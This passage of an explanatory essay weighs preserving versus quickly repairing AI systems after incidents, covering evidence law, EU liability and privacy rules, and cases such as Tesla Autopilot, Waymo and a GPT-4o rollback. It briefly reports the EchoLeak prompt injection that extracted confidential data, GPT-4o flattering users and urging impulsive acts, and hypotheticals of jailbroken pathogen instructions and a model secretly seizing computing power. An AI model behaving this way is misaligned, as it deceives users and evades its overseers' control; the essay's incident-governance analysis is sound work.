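The loss would damage the family's case, since four of the eight test runs described earlier need the faulty weights. A judge might let the jury hear about the deletion, or stop the provider from arguing that the hospital's new protocol caused the misses. The committee thought it inappropriate, though, to bar all evidence for a party's central or only defence unless the party had acted with intent. On these facts the court couldn't tell the jury to presume the weights would have harmed the provider's case.

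Now suppose the family's lawyer sends a preservation letter at noon, asking the provider to keep the version that was running on the night of the death, and the engineers overwrite the weights at six anyway. *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records* (Mack, 2026) reports that fifteen state attorneys general made a similar preservation demand of OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in.

The provider can no longer argue that it didn't foresee a lawsuit or didn't know which evidence mattered. But the letter doesn't prove intent by itself. If it sat unread in the legal department while the engineers ran their usual script, the loss was careless, perhaps grossly so, and the court still can't impose the severe sanctions. The court would be much more suspicious if the engineers had read the letter, had the storage ready and saved everything except the weights. Even if they wanted to protect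 patients, they could also have intended to keep the old model away from the family's expert.

A provider that carelessly deletes a model faces less risk in federal court than one might expect. Disobeying a court order is riskier than ignoring a lawyer's letter, because a separate part of Rule 37 allows sanctions for breaching discovery orders. Many injury claims also go to state courts, which have their own rules on spoliation, and some of those courts punish negligent losses more severely.

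### Do weights and live state count as stored information?

Model weights almost certainly count as electronically stored information under Rule 37(e), though the rule doesn't mention them. Federal Rule 34 describes such information broadly enough to cover data in any medium from which someone can obtain information. People can't read much from a file of weights directly, but an expert can load it and observe how the model behaves. Prompts, settings, document stores and saved agent memories qualify even more clearly.

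The duty to preserve live state is less certain. In *Columbia Pictures v. Bunnell*, a 2007 case about the file-sharing site TorrentSpy, a federal court in California treated visitor data held briefly in a server's working memory as stored information. The court ordered the site to start keeping the data but didn't punish it for earlier losses, and warned that the decision didn't create a duty to save working memory in every case. By that reasoning, the text a model received about one patient would probably count as stored information, even if it existed for only a few seconds. A hospital that failed to capture the text wouldn't necessarily have acted unreasonably. A court would probably consider how difficult it would have been to capture and whether anyone had asked for it.

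The classification matters because courts can punish the loss of physical evidence without proof of intent. In *Silvestri v. General Motors*, which the *Judicature* article *Rule 37(e)* also discusses, the plaintiff failed to preserve the car at issue before General Motors could examine it. The appeals court upheld dismissal, regardless of the plaintiff's state of mind, because the manufacturer could no longer defend itself properly. Rule 37(e) depends on the form of the evidence, and a sepsis model's weights are an electronic file. This weakens any argument by a family that a deleted model is equivalent to the car, though the argument has some force because the missing evidence in both cases is the product itself. If the tool ran inside a bedside monitor and the hospital threw the monitor away, the family could plausibly invoke the stricter rule for physical evidence.

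### Can a lawyer use the repair to prove fault?

Federal Rule of Evidence 407 removes much of the risk that a jury will treat a provider's quick repair as an admission of fault. Under the rule, as set out in Counsel Stack's *Federal Rules of Evidence*, if a measure would have made an earlier injury less likely, a lawyer can't use it to prove negligence, culpable conduct, a defect in the product or its design, or the need for a warning. The Evidence Code, a guide for trial lawyers, describes the rule's purpose as encouraging safety improvements without penalising the repair.

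In the sepsis case, the provider lowered the alert threshold on Monday evening, but the family couldn't use that change to argue to the jury that the old threshold was too high. They could use it for another purpose, such as contradicting a witness. If the provider claimed that no safer threshold was feasible, the family could point out that it had installed one within hours.

The protection has other gaps. Since a 1997 amendment, it has covered only measures taken after the injury in question, so if a tool is repaired on Monday and misses a patient on Tuesday, that patient can bring up the repair. Courts also disagree about what counts as a measure, and some won't extend the protection to an internal report on what went wrong. State rules vary too. Under Texas Evidence's *Rule 407 Texas Rules of Evidence*, a manufacturer's written notice to a purchaser about a defect is admissible to prove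 the defect. A provider that emails its hospitals to say the last update was defective creates evidence against itself in Texas, though it would be reckless not to warn them.

Rule 407 restricts how a lawyer can use the new threshold in court. The old threshold and weights remain ordinary evidence of what the tool did to the patient, so the rule does not excuse a provider for losing the earlier version. A provider can make the repair with little fear that it will look like an admission, as long as it keeps a copy of the version it replaces.

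### The EU's new product liability rules

European law puts more pressure on a company that can't produce the evidence. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive, treats software as a product and lets people claim compensation for death, injury and certain other damage caused by a defective one. It covers products first marketed or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original text started coverage a day later, which would have left products marketed on 9 December outside both the old and new directives. The Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* corrected the date. A sepsis tool sold in 2025 remains under the old directive unless a court decides that a later update changed it substantially enough to make it a new product.

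Under Article 9, a claimant must first present enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. The defendant must then disclose relevant evidence "at the defendant's disposal", but only what is necessary and proportionate. Courts can protect trade secrets, so a judge might let an expert test the model's weights in a secure room without giving the claimant a copy. A court can also require the defendant to present technical evidence in an understandable form. The law firm CMS calls this a novelty, because independent experts have usually done that work.

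Under Article 10, the court presumes that the product was defective if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence. The claimant doesn't have to show that the defendant meant to hide anything, which makes Article 10 much harsher than Rule 37(e). If the harm is also of a kind that typically follows from the defect, the court presumes that the defect caused it.

The outcome is less clear if the provider deleted the faulty weights before anyone sued. The provider could argue that it hasn't failed to disclose anything, because a deleted file is no longer at its disposal. This argument is decent on a literal reading, and the directive contains no general duty to preserve evidence before a lawsuit. But accepting it would reward a company for deleting evidence early, so a court might refuse to read Article 10 that way.

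Deletion could backfire even if the provider won that argument. Article 10 also requires a court to presume a defect, or its causal link with the harm, when the claimant faces excessive difficulty in proving it and shows that it is likely. A family whose expert can't run the model could easily cite that as a difficulty. The provider may rebut the presumption, but the best way to do so would often be to test the version it deleted. If the hospital's new protocol caused the misses, such a test would have been the easiest way to prove it.

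The directive also encourages repair. A manufacturer can't avoid liability by arguing that the defect arose after the sale if the cause was a software update under its control or the lack of an update needed for safety. Releasing a better version doesn't by itself prove that the old one was defective. But a court assessing the old version must take into account any recall or other safety intervention by the manufacturer, so the repair isn't protected as it would be under Rule 407.

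Injured people have three years to sue from when they knew or should have known of the damage, the defect and the company responsible. The right to compensation normally expires ten years after the product reached the market, or 25 years if an injury took a long time to appear. The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs covers only a small part of these periods.

### Laws that require deletion

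The sepsis tool's logs contain health data about thousands of people, most of whom will never sue. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires organisations to keep identifiable personal data no longer than necessary for the purpose of the processing. Article 17 gives people the right to have their data erased in certain circumstances.

That right has an exception where an organisation needs the data to establish, exercise or defend legal claims. The hospital can therefore refuse to erase the missed patients' records while a claim is likely. It can probably keep some records of correctly screened patients too, because an expert will want to compare the two groups. The exception covers only what those claims require, so it doesn't justify keeping every hospital record indefinitely in case of a future lawsuit. To satisfy both duties, the hospital could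 move the relevant records to separate storage, restrict access to them and delete them when the claims end.

A separate exception for legal obligations covers only those under EU or member-state law. An American preservation order doesn't qualify by itself, so a company that receives one has to rely mainly on the exception for legal claims.

Keeping a model's weights also raises a data-protection problem, because a model can sometimes reproduce personal data from its training. In a 2024 opinion, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, said that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous. It also said that a regulator may in some cases order a company to erase a model developed with unlawfully processed data.

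The US Federal Trade Commission, the consumer-protection agency, already uses that remedy. In 2021 it ordered Everalbum, which ran a photo-storage app, to delete facial-recognition models built with its users' photos. Its 2023 case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid is closer to an AI incident. The agency alleged that the chain's facial-recognition system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters, and the settlement required Rite Aid to delete the images it had collected and any algorithms built from them.

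Deletion of this kind stops a company from profiting from data it shouldn't have used, but it also removes the system that a wrongly accused customer's expert might want to test. This conflict is reduced because the FTC normally investigates before it obtains a deletion order. Its orders also often let a company keep material that other laws or pending litigation require it to preserve. A company under a deletion order should check for that exception before it destroys anything. If the order doesn't contain one, the company should consult the agency or the court.

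### The order to keep ChatGPT's logs

Preservation and privacy have conflicted most sharply in the copyright case that *The New York Times* brought against OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023. The *Times* and other news organisations wanted ChatGPT's answers as evidence that it reproduced their articles. OpenAI was deleting some ChatGPT conversations, either at users' request or under its normal retention policy.

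In January 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to order OpenAI to keep everything, but asked whether it could separate or anonymise the conversations that users wanted deleted. OpenAI never told her that it had done so or would do so without a court order. On 13 May she therefore directed it to preserve and separate all output logs that it would otherwise delete, including those that users or privacy laws required it to erase (Wang, 2025, *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*).

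In *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation et al* (2025), OpenAI objected that the order threatened the privacy of hundreds of millions of users and that no evidence justified its breadth. Bloomberg Government's *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case* (2025) reports that Wang had already tried to reassure users that the order was "not forever". District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on 26 June. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), he thought it permissible to infer that some users would delete their chats because they were using ChatGPT to infringe copyright. OpenAI also argued that the order conflicted with the GDPR. Dataconomy reports that Stein rejected this argument because the company's terms of service allowed it to keep data for legal reasons. Those terms may answer a complaint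 that OpenAI broke its promises to users, but a company can't use its terms of service to exempt itself from the GDPR.

The blanket order lasted about four and a half months. In October the parties agreed to end it (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order*, 2025). From 26 September, OpenAI could resume its normal deletion of new logs. It had to keep the logs it had already set aside, except those from requests made in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. It also had to continue saving logs from accounts linked to websites that the news organisations had identified. The agreement did not change the parties' obligations under Rule 37(e).

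Wang later ordered OpenAI to give the news organisations a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and found the privacy safeguards sufficient, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Ordered to Hand Over 20M ChatGPT Logs*. A copyright expert can look for copied articles without knowing who typed each prompt, but an investigator of the sepsis tool needs to connect each answer with what happened to that patient. The hospital would therefore have to replace names with codes and keep the key.

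The case is also a poor model for an AI incident because the order came 17 months after the lawsuit began and applied only to future deletions. That would be far too late to save logs that a provider keeps for 30 days. The order also covered logs but not model weights. Dataconomy reports that the *Times* wants the court to order the destruction of models trained on its work. Any such destruction would have to wait until nobody needs the models as evidence.

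In July 2026 the news organisations asked the court to sanction OpenAI for what their lawyer called "hiding and destroying evidence" (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*). Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* describes accusations that OpenAI deleted ChatGPT conversation logs and, for two years, concealed tools for searching its training data and outputs. To obtain Rule 37(e)'s harshest sanctions for the deleted logs, the news organisations would have to prove that OpenAI deleted them to keep them out of the case.

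## The case for leaving the system unaltered until it has been examined

The most cautious response to an AI incident is to not patch, retrain, clean or restart the system until investigators have examined it, however confident the engineers are in their fix. Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla’s Liability in Crash Case* (2025) reports similar advice about cars from Phil Koopman, who has worked on autonomous vehicle safety for about 30 years. He told an audience that after a serious Tesla crash, people should "make sure nobody touches" the car's computer. The strict reading of Article 73(6) is a milder legal version of this rule, since it forbids alterations only until the authority has been told about them.

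Hardly anyone argues that this rule should have no exceptions. Koopman's advice was about the computer in one wrecked car, and it doesn't imply that Tesla should leave a known fault in every other car on the road. But the reasons for protecting that computer apply to many AI systems.

### Evidence that exists in one place

On 25 April 2019, a Tesla Model S hit a parked vehicle in Key Largo, Florida, and the couple standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and Dillon Angulo was severely injured. The driver had switched on Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, and had looked away to pick up a dropped phone.

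Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash* that the car immediately uploaded the most important record, a "collision snapshot" of what its cameras had detected, to Tesla's servers. Once the servers confirmed receipt, the car's software marked the local copy for deletion, as Teslas normally do. A Tesla engineer later testified that someone at the company had probably deleted the central copy too. Tesla told the families' lawyers for years that it didn't have the data, then said in court that the data had been on its servers all along. That last statement is hard to reconcile with the engineer's testimony.

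The local copy survived in the Autopilot control unit, a metal box that the Florida Highway Patrol had taken from the wreck and kept. Two months after the crash, a police investigator took the box to a Tesla service centre for help. The technician there said he never powered it on, but Tesla withdrew that testimony after finding evidence that he had. According to a forensic engineer who testified for the families, powering on the unit starts automatic processes that can include a software update, which might have overwritten the snapshot.

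In 2024 the families' lawyers got the computer back from the police. Tesla suggested powering it on to see what it held. The lawyers were being advised by a hacker who had spent years taking such computers apart, and he objected strongly. The two sides eventually agreed on terms for access, although Electrek (2025) describes a court order for a bit-for-bit image of the memory chip. Working from a forensic copy, the hacker found the key data within minutes. The lawyers' reconstruction showed that the system had detected a pedestrian about 116 feet away and had plotted a path through the parked vehicle.

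In August 2025 a jury found Tesla 33% responsible for a pedestrian's death involving a Model S, leaving the company owing $243 million. In July 2026 the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked a federal appeals court to overturn the verdict or at least cut the punitive damages, according to the Chinese news report *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (凤凰网科技, 2026).

For five years, the only copy of the evidence the families could reach was in a box that nobody had repaired, updated or put back to work. An AI system in a hospital may hold evidence in the same way, for instance in an agent's notes on a patient that nobody has exported. The case supports leaving a system unaltered until someone has copied it, but it is weaker support for leaving the system alone indefinitely, because the hacker worked from a copy.

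### The people who make the fix have a stake in the answer

After an AI incident, the engineers who know how to repair the system usually work for a company that the evidence could embarrass. In the sepsis case, the provider would prefer to find that the hospital's new protocol caused the missed alerts, and the hospital would prefer to find that the provider's new weights did. Each can alter the part of the system that might implicate it and describe the change as a repair.

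Ezell and colleagues observe that developers have poor incentives to share some of their findings and may not use the best methods of causal analysis. Their example is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's office assistant, 365 Copilot, that let an attacker extract confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions. Microsoft fixed the flaw after researchers reported it, but the public notices didn't explain why the assistant had followed the hidden instructions. Ezell and colleagues argue that outsiders would need the activity logs, the reasoning transcripts and a record of the patch to judge whether the fix was adequate.

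This can happen without bad faith. Tesla's lawyer called the company "clumsy" with the crash data and argued that the snapshot helped its defence because it showed that the driver had time to react. The judge didn't find enough evidence that Tesla had withheld the data on purpose. She ordered it to pay what the families had spent on recovering the data, which was a small sum compared with the verdict.

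A rule against altering the system has an advantage over penalties imposed afterwards, because a court doesn't have to work out years later what an engineer intended. The harshest sanctions under Rule 37(e) require proof of intent, which the families in the Benavides case couldn't provide even with the recovered data.

### Waymo fixed one cause and the violations continued

A fix can also fail because the engineers have found only part of the problem. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis in Austin repeatedly drove past school buses that were loading or unloading children with their red lights flashing, although Texas law requires drivers to stop for them.

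Waymo gave its explanation in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car-safety regulator. A software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted the behaviour of other road users. After a car had stopped for a bus, the software could wrongly calculate that the car was blocking the bus, and drive on. Waymo's engineers identified the problem in October. The company installed a fix in all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November and filed a formal recall covering the same fix in December.

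Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), a letter sent to Waymo on 20 November, reported 19 violations since the start of the school year. Five occurred after Waymo said in a letter of 5 November that software updates were in place. Some of those five may have involved cars that hadn't yet received the update, but that can't explain the later violations. By mid-January the district had counted 24, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.

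The November fix could hardly have addressed the cause of one of the January cases. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by federal accident investigators at the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes a Waymo car that stopped correctly for a bus on 12 January and sent a remote human assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out.

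In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, Koopman also disputes Waymo's account of the earlier violations. In many of the videos, he writes, the car doesn't visibly stop or even slow down, so a fault that makes a stopped car move off too soon can't be the whole explanation. One way to settle this would be to run the August software on the recorded data from each encounter, which is possible only if someone has kept both.

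The federal investigations are still open. The NTSB began its inquiry on 23 January 2026, according to Education Week (2026). NHTSA opened a "recall query" on 6 November 2026, after finding that most of the incidents reported during its first investigation came after Waymo had finished installing the fix. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the query covers 2,895 cars. The query is meant to establish whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents.

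The fix may still have helped a good deal. NHTSA's finding compares about two months of violations before the fix with a period after it that may have lasted nearly a year. In Austin, the district recorded about 1.5 violations a week up to 20 November, then five in the next eight weeks, or roughly 0.6 a week, although those weeks included the winter holidays. Waymo says it has had no school-bus citation since March 2026 (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). There is also no sign the update destroyed evidence. Waymo owns the cars and knows which software each one was running, and cameras on the buses recorded the violations independently.

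So the case is good evidence that a company can find a real cause, fix it, and wrongly treat it as the only one, but not that the fix hid anything. Examining the unaltered software encounter by encounter might have shown in November that the diagnosis was incomplete. It might still have missed the remote assistant's mistake, which a test of the software alone wouldn't reproduce.

### Nobody knows in advance what to save

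An engineer who saves evidence before a repair has to decide what counts as evidence, often in one afternoon and with a theory of the fault already in mind. Dehghantanha and Homayoun point out that an accurate rerun may depend on how the inputs were prepared, the state of the document store and any connected tools, and how requests were routed between models, as well as the model version, settings and random seed. They also list at least seven kinds of attack or failure that might be responsible, from poisoned training data to gradual drift in the model's behaviour, and add that the model may have worked as designed and still done harm. Several of these possible causes look the same from outside the system.

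In a variation on the sepsis case, the provider's engineers suspect the new weights, so they save the weights, the prompt, the threshold and the protocol documents, and then install a new release. Three months later, an investigator notices that most of the missed patients had their blood tested at one laboratory, which had switched its lactate results from milligrams per decilitre to millimoles per litre. A result of 4 is dangerously high in the new unit but no cause for concern in the old one. To find out whether the tool confused the two, the investigator needs the small program that prepared the results for the model. The new release replaced that program, and the engineers didn't save the old one because they didn't suspect it.

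A proper snapshot would have included the program, but a snapshot is only as complete as the list its makers worked from, and leaving the system alone doesn't require a list. This advantage is probably greatest for AI agents, whose behaviour depends on memory and many outside tools. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) warns that existing memory systems for such agents may not support incident investigation well enough.

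However, the system can change even if the hospital leaves its own documents and settings alone. The laboratory may change its software again, or the provider may update a model that the hospital reaches over the internet. Keeping such a system unaltered requires several organisations to act together, and one of them may not know that there has been an incident.

### A system can be unaltered and switched off

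The obvious objection is that leaving the system unaltered prolongs the harm. If the tool keeps missing septic patients while investigators work out why, more patients will die.

A system can be switched off and still stay unaltered. The police kept the Autopilot unit for five years without endangering anyone. The hospital can likewise suspend its tool while its nurses screen by hand. This greatly reduces the conflict between protecting patients and protecting evidence, although somebody still has to save the short-lived data.

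Suspension can also be partial. The Austin school district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that they would obey the law. On 24 November, Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, asked Waymo on NHTSA's behalf whether it had done so or planned to. Waymo refused the district's request because it believed its software fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). If it had agreed, its engineers could have taken longer over the diagnosis without putting children at risk on their way to school.

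A year later, Waymo took an approach closer to this with a different fault. Its cars had entered closed freeway lanes 11 times, and it recalled 4,488 vehicles before it had a final fix. *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* (Hale, 2026) reports that the cars will stay off freeways until the fix is ready. Restricting where a system operates doesn't by itself preserve the software, but it removes the pressure to change it immediately.

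### When suspension is not enough

Examination can take much longer than people can manage without the system. The NTSB took 50 days to publish its preliminary report on the 12 January violation, and the report included no finding on the cause. If the hospital had to wait 50 days, its nurses would have to screen 20,000 patients by hand. Other services have no manual substitute. Hugging Face, which rebuilt its compromised servers in July 2026, could hardly have kept its platform offline until outsiders had examined every machine.

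The fallback may also be worse than the faulty system. Suppose that ten of the hospital's 400 daily patients develop sepsis. The faulty tool misses three of them, tired nurses with a checklist miss four, and the repaired tool would miss one. If the hospital suspends the tool, it misses one more patient a day than if it ran the tool with the fault, and three more than if it repaired it. Over a 50-day examination, it would miss 150 patients whom the repaired tool would have caught. These figures are invented, but a hospital that bought the tool because hand screening missed too many patients could easily be in this position.

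Waymo made a similar argument. It told an Austin television station that its cars had 12 times fewer crashes injuring pedestrians than human drivers, so taking them off the road might put more people at risk. Human drivers also break the law around school buses, and five other vehicles illegally passed the same bus on 12 January. Koopman replies that a robotaxi should be at least as safe as a careful human driver in each situation, and that a good overall record doesn't excuse dangerous behavior in one of them. He compares 24 violations by about 200 Waymo cars in Austin with a rate of roughly 1% among human drivers. That comparison is rough, since a robotaxi probably passes far more school buses in a week than a private car does. His principle is still sound, and it supports suspending the service during school-bus hours, when Waymo compares worst with human drivers.

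The hardest case is a flaw shared by thousands of copies. Police can easily store one crashed car, but when 3,067 cars run the same software, setting one aside doesn't protect anyone from the others. The company can suspend them all, which may be excessive after an incident involving a single car, or it can keep a few as evidence and repair the rest. The second option is sensible, but it exempts almost the whole fleet from the rule against altering the system. A model that serves every customer from a data centre has no separate physical unit to set aside, so the provider has to suspend it for everyone or make a copy.

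### How often does a hasty fix hide the cause?

The strength of this position depends on how often a quick repair has hidden a cause that an untouched system would have revealed, and nobody seems to have counted. In the Benavides case, the danger to the evidence came from deletion and from powering on the unit, and the evidence survived. Waymo's fix was incomplete, but later violations revealed the remaining problem. Dehghantanha and Homayoun use an invented case of an updated model to show how a cause could disappear.

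Such cases are hard to count because a repair that only conceals the fault looks like one that fixes it. If the harm stops, few people go back to check the diagnosis, and if the old version is gone they can't. A useful count would need incidents in which someone kept the original system, the engineers recorded their explanation at the time of the fix, and independent investigators later tested that explanation on the original. A hospital could then use the share of explanations that failed the test to roughly estimate what it stands to lose by repairing its tool on the first evening.

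## The case for repairing the system at once

The main reason to repair an AI system as soon as a fix exists, without waiting for investigators, is that anyone who knows how widely people use the system can estimate the harm from a delay. Nobody has counted how often a hasty repair hides the cause of an incident. A doctor who misreads a chart harms one patient and may read the next chart correctly, but faulty software can repeat its error at every use and in every copy until somebody changes it.

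### How harm grows with each hour of delay

The expected harm from a delay is the product of four numbers:

*extra harm = copies in use × uses per copy per hour × extra chance of harm per use × hours of delay*

The third number compares the faulty version with the repaired one. In the invented hospital, the faulty tool misses two more septic patients a day than the repaired tool would, which is 0.5% of its 400 screenings. If other hospitals of the same size run the same version, the extra missed patients add up as follows:

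| Hospitals running the faulty version | One hour | One day | 50 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 2 | 100 |
| 20 | 1.7 | 40 | 2,000 |
| 200 | 17 | 400 | 20,000 |

The last column assumes that investigators need 50 days. Doubling the failure rate would double every figure in the table. Switching the tool off doesn't necessarily help, because the nurses in this example miss more patients than the tool does.

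The value of the evidence doesn't grow in the same way. An investigator learns little more from 200 copies of the same weights than from one, although each hospital's documents and settings may differ. The more widely a provider has distributed a tool, the harder it is to justify leaving every copy unrepaired.

For some systems, even an hour's delay before a repair is too long. *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) gives the example of Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in under an hour in 2012 because of a software glitch. If the firm had spent that hour writing to a regulator before touching the software, it would have lost at least that much before starting the repair.

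The formula also assumes that the chance of harm per use stays constant. But once a flaw becomes known, other people can exploit it deliberately, and the chance rises. In a hypothetical scenario from O'Brien and colleagues, attackers learn to get past a model's safety filters faster than its developer can patch them, and the model starts giving out instructions for making a dangerous pathogen. The developer considers keeping the model available to trusted customers, but withdraws it from everyone after deciding that the attackers could break into those customers' accounts.

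The moral argument for immediate repair is that a duty to protect people outranks a duty to explain what happened to them. Courts can partly compensate for missing evidence, as with the EU's presumption that a product was defective, but nothing can reverse the death of a patient while engineers wait for permission. An explanation is also valuable largely because it prevents further harm, so accepting further harm to get one makes little sense.

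This argument is strong when the repair removes the danger. It is weaker when the engineers have misunderstood the fault, as Waymo's may have done, because protecting the next person may then depend on finding the real cause. But an incomplete repair can still prevent some harm while the investigation continues, provided it doesn't destroy the evidence investigators need.

### An early plan for withdrawing models

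*Deployment Corrections*, which the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy published in September 2023, is an early and detailed statement of how developers of the most capable models should plan for a rollback. It assumes that testing before release will miss some dangers, so developers need ways to restrict a model that is already in use. O'Brien and colleagues call these deployment corrections. They include blocking particular users, limiting how often people can use the model, removing features, prohibiting certain uses and shutting the model down. They work only while the developer controls access, so a developer can't recall a model whose weights anyone can download.

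Much of the work comes before an incident, when the developer sets thresholds that trigger a correction, decides who can order one, and agrees on a fallback with safety-critical customers. The fallback might be the previous model, ordinary software or human staff. The hospital would know before the first missed patient whether its nurses could take over or the provider would switch it to last month's version.

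O'Brien and colleagues distinguish between containing an incident and remediating it. Containment limits the damage, for instance by disabling an account or restricting access to approved customers. Remediation fixes the underlying problem, which may require changing the model and then testing that the repair works and hasn't caused new faults. A review of the root cause comes afterwards.

People who want an immediate repair should usually ask for a rollback rather than retraining. A rollback to a version that worked can happen within hours, and nobody has to understand the fault first. Retraining depends on a diagnosis, and a provider that rushes it may produce a second faulty model.

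The plan recommends monitoring, logs and a root-cause review, but doesn't tell developers to preserve the withdrawn model for that review. One of its shutdown options, decommissioning, can include destroying the model's data and systems. But another of its invented scenarios depends on the model surviving. In it, a model secretly takes over other users' requests to get more computing power. The security team shuts it down before dawn without waking the chief executive, and later runs technical evaluations which show that the model was responsible. The team could hardly have run those evaluations if the emergency procedure had deleted the weights.

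Later work has partly filled the gap. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) includes deployment corrections in a wider security plan and requires continuous logging and monitoring to support them. The Coalition for Secure AI's 2025 framework adds forensic copies. In April 2025, OpenAI carried out a rollback of this kind on one of the most widely used AI products in the world.

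### How OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update

OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes it as endorsing harmful and delusional statements.

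By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the worst effects quickly, and on Monday 28 April it began moving users back to the previous version. The full rollback took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new problems. The Decoder (2025) reports that free users moved first, overnight, with paying users due to follow later on Tuesday.

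At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Suppose that one in a million of them did something seriously harmful each week because the new version encouraged it. This rate is invented, but it would mean 500 people a week. At that rate, leaving the update in place for a 50-day examination would have harmed more than 3,500 people. OpenAI already had an older version it could restore, so its users had nothing to gain from the wait.

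Rolling back an update may remove only part of a fault. Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that "the last couple of" updates had made the model too flattering. If so, the version OpenAI restored may have had some of the same fault. A provider that rolls back should test the old version for the fault, even if only after restoring it.

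OpenAI published its longer analysis on 2 May, four days after the rollback began, and could explain fairly precisely why it had released the update. Its automated tests had given good results, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery before release and decided to trust the positive results. The company established all of this from its records and its employees' memories, without needing to run the withdrawn model.

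OpenAI was much less certain about the technical cause. The update had combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory and fresher data. One change rewarded the model during training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI thought, in an "early assessment", that the changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery. It had also seen cases in which ChatGPT's memory of a user made the flattery worse, but had no evidence that memory did so broadly.

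To reach a firmer conclusion than "may have", OpenAI would have to train versions of the model with some of the changes left out. If a reconstructed model flatters people, its developers need the withdrawn version to check that it does so in the same way and to the same degree. They also need the original weights and system prompt to find out how much Sunday night's patch achieved.

The withdrawn version is useful for checking new tests as well as for assigning blame. OpenAI promised to add tests for flattery to its release process, and the easiest way to check such a test is to confirm that it fails a model known to flatter people. OpenAI doesn't say in either post whether it kept the withdrawn version. Storing it would have cost very little, since the rollback was possible only because the company had stored the version before it.

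### How regulators repaired thousands of Airbus jets

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark was cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air when its nose dropped without any command from the pilots. According to preliminary information in BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, a notice from France's air accident investigators, the drop lasted four or five seconds before the autopilot corrected it. The aircraft lost only about 100 feet, but 18 passengers and four flight attendants suffered minor injuries, according to the NTSB's report as reproduced by NTSB Reports (2025). The pilots diverted to Tampa.

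Flight data led JetBlue's technicians to one of the aircraft's elevator aileron computers (ELACs), which move the control surfaces that tilt the nose up or down and roll the aircraft. According to the airline's maintenance report, quoted in AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025*, they replaced the computer and cleared the aircraft to fly. It was back in service by 5 November, when AirlineGeeks published *A320’s Sudden Descent Linked to Faulty Computer* (2025).

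The evidence went elsewhere. The flight data recorder and cockpit voice recorder went to the NTSB's laboratory in Washington. The ELACs went to a plant in France run by their manufacturer, Thales, which examined them with NTSB investigators present. Other aircraft parts went to their manufacturers for testing.

On 28 November Airbus told airlines that the computers were vulnerable when running software version L104. In its public statement, Airbus (2025) said that "intense solar radiation" could corrupt data critical to the flight controls. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued emergency orders the same day. Under the European order, as restated in EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), airlines had to return each affected aircraft to the earlier version, L103+, before its next flight after 29 November. The only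 exception allowed up to three flights, without passengers, to reach a place where mechanics could do the work.

Around 6,000 aircraft were potentially affected. A second statement from Airbus (2025) said that fewer than 100 still needed the change by 1 December. ch-aviation (2025) reported at the time that the repair on newer aircraft was essentially a reversal of a recent software update and took a few hours at most, while older aircraft needed new hardware. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) estimates that about 550 aircraft on the US register might need the repair, at three hours of labour each, or $255 per aircraft before parts.

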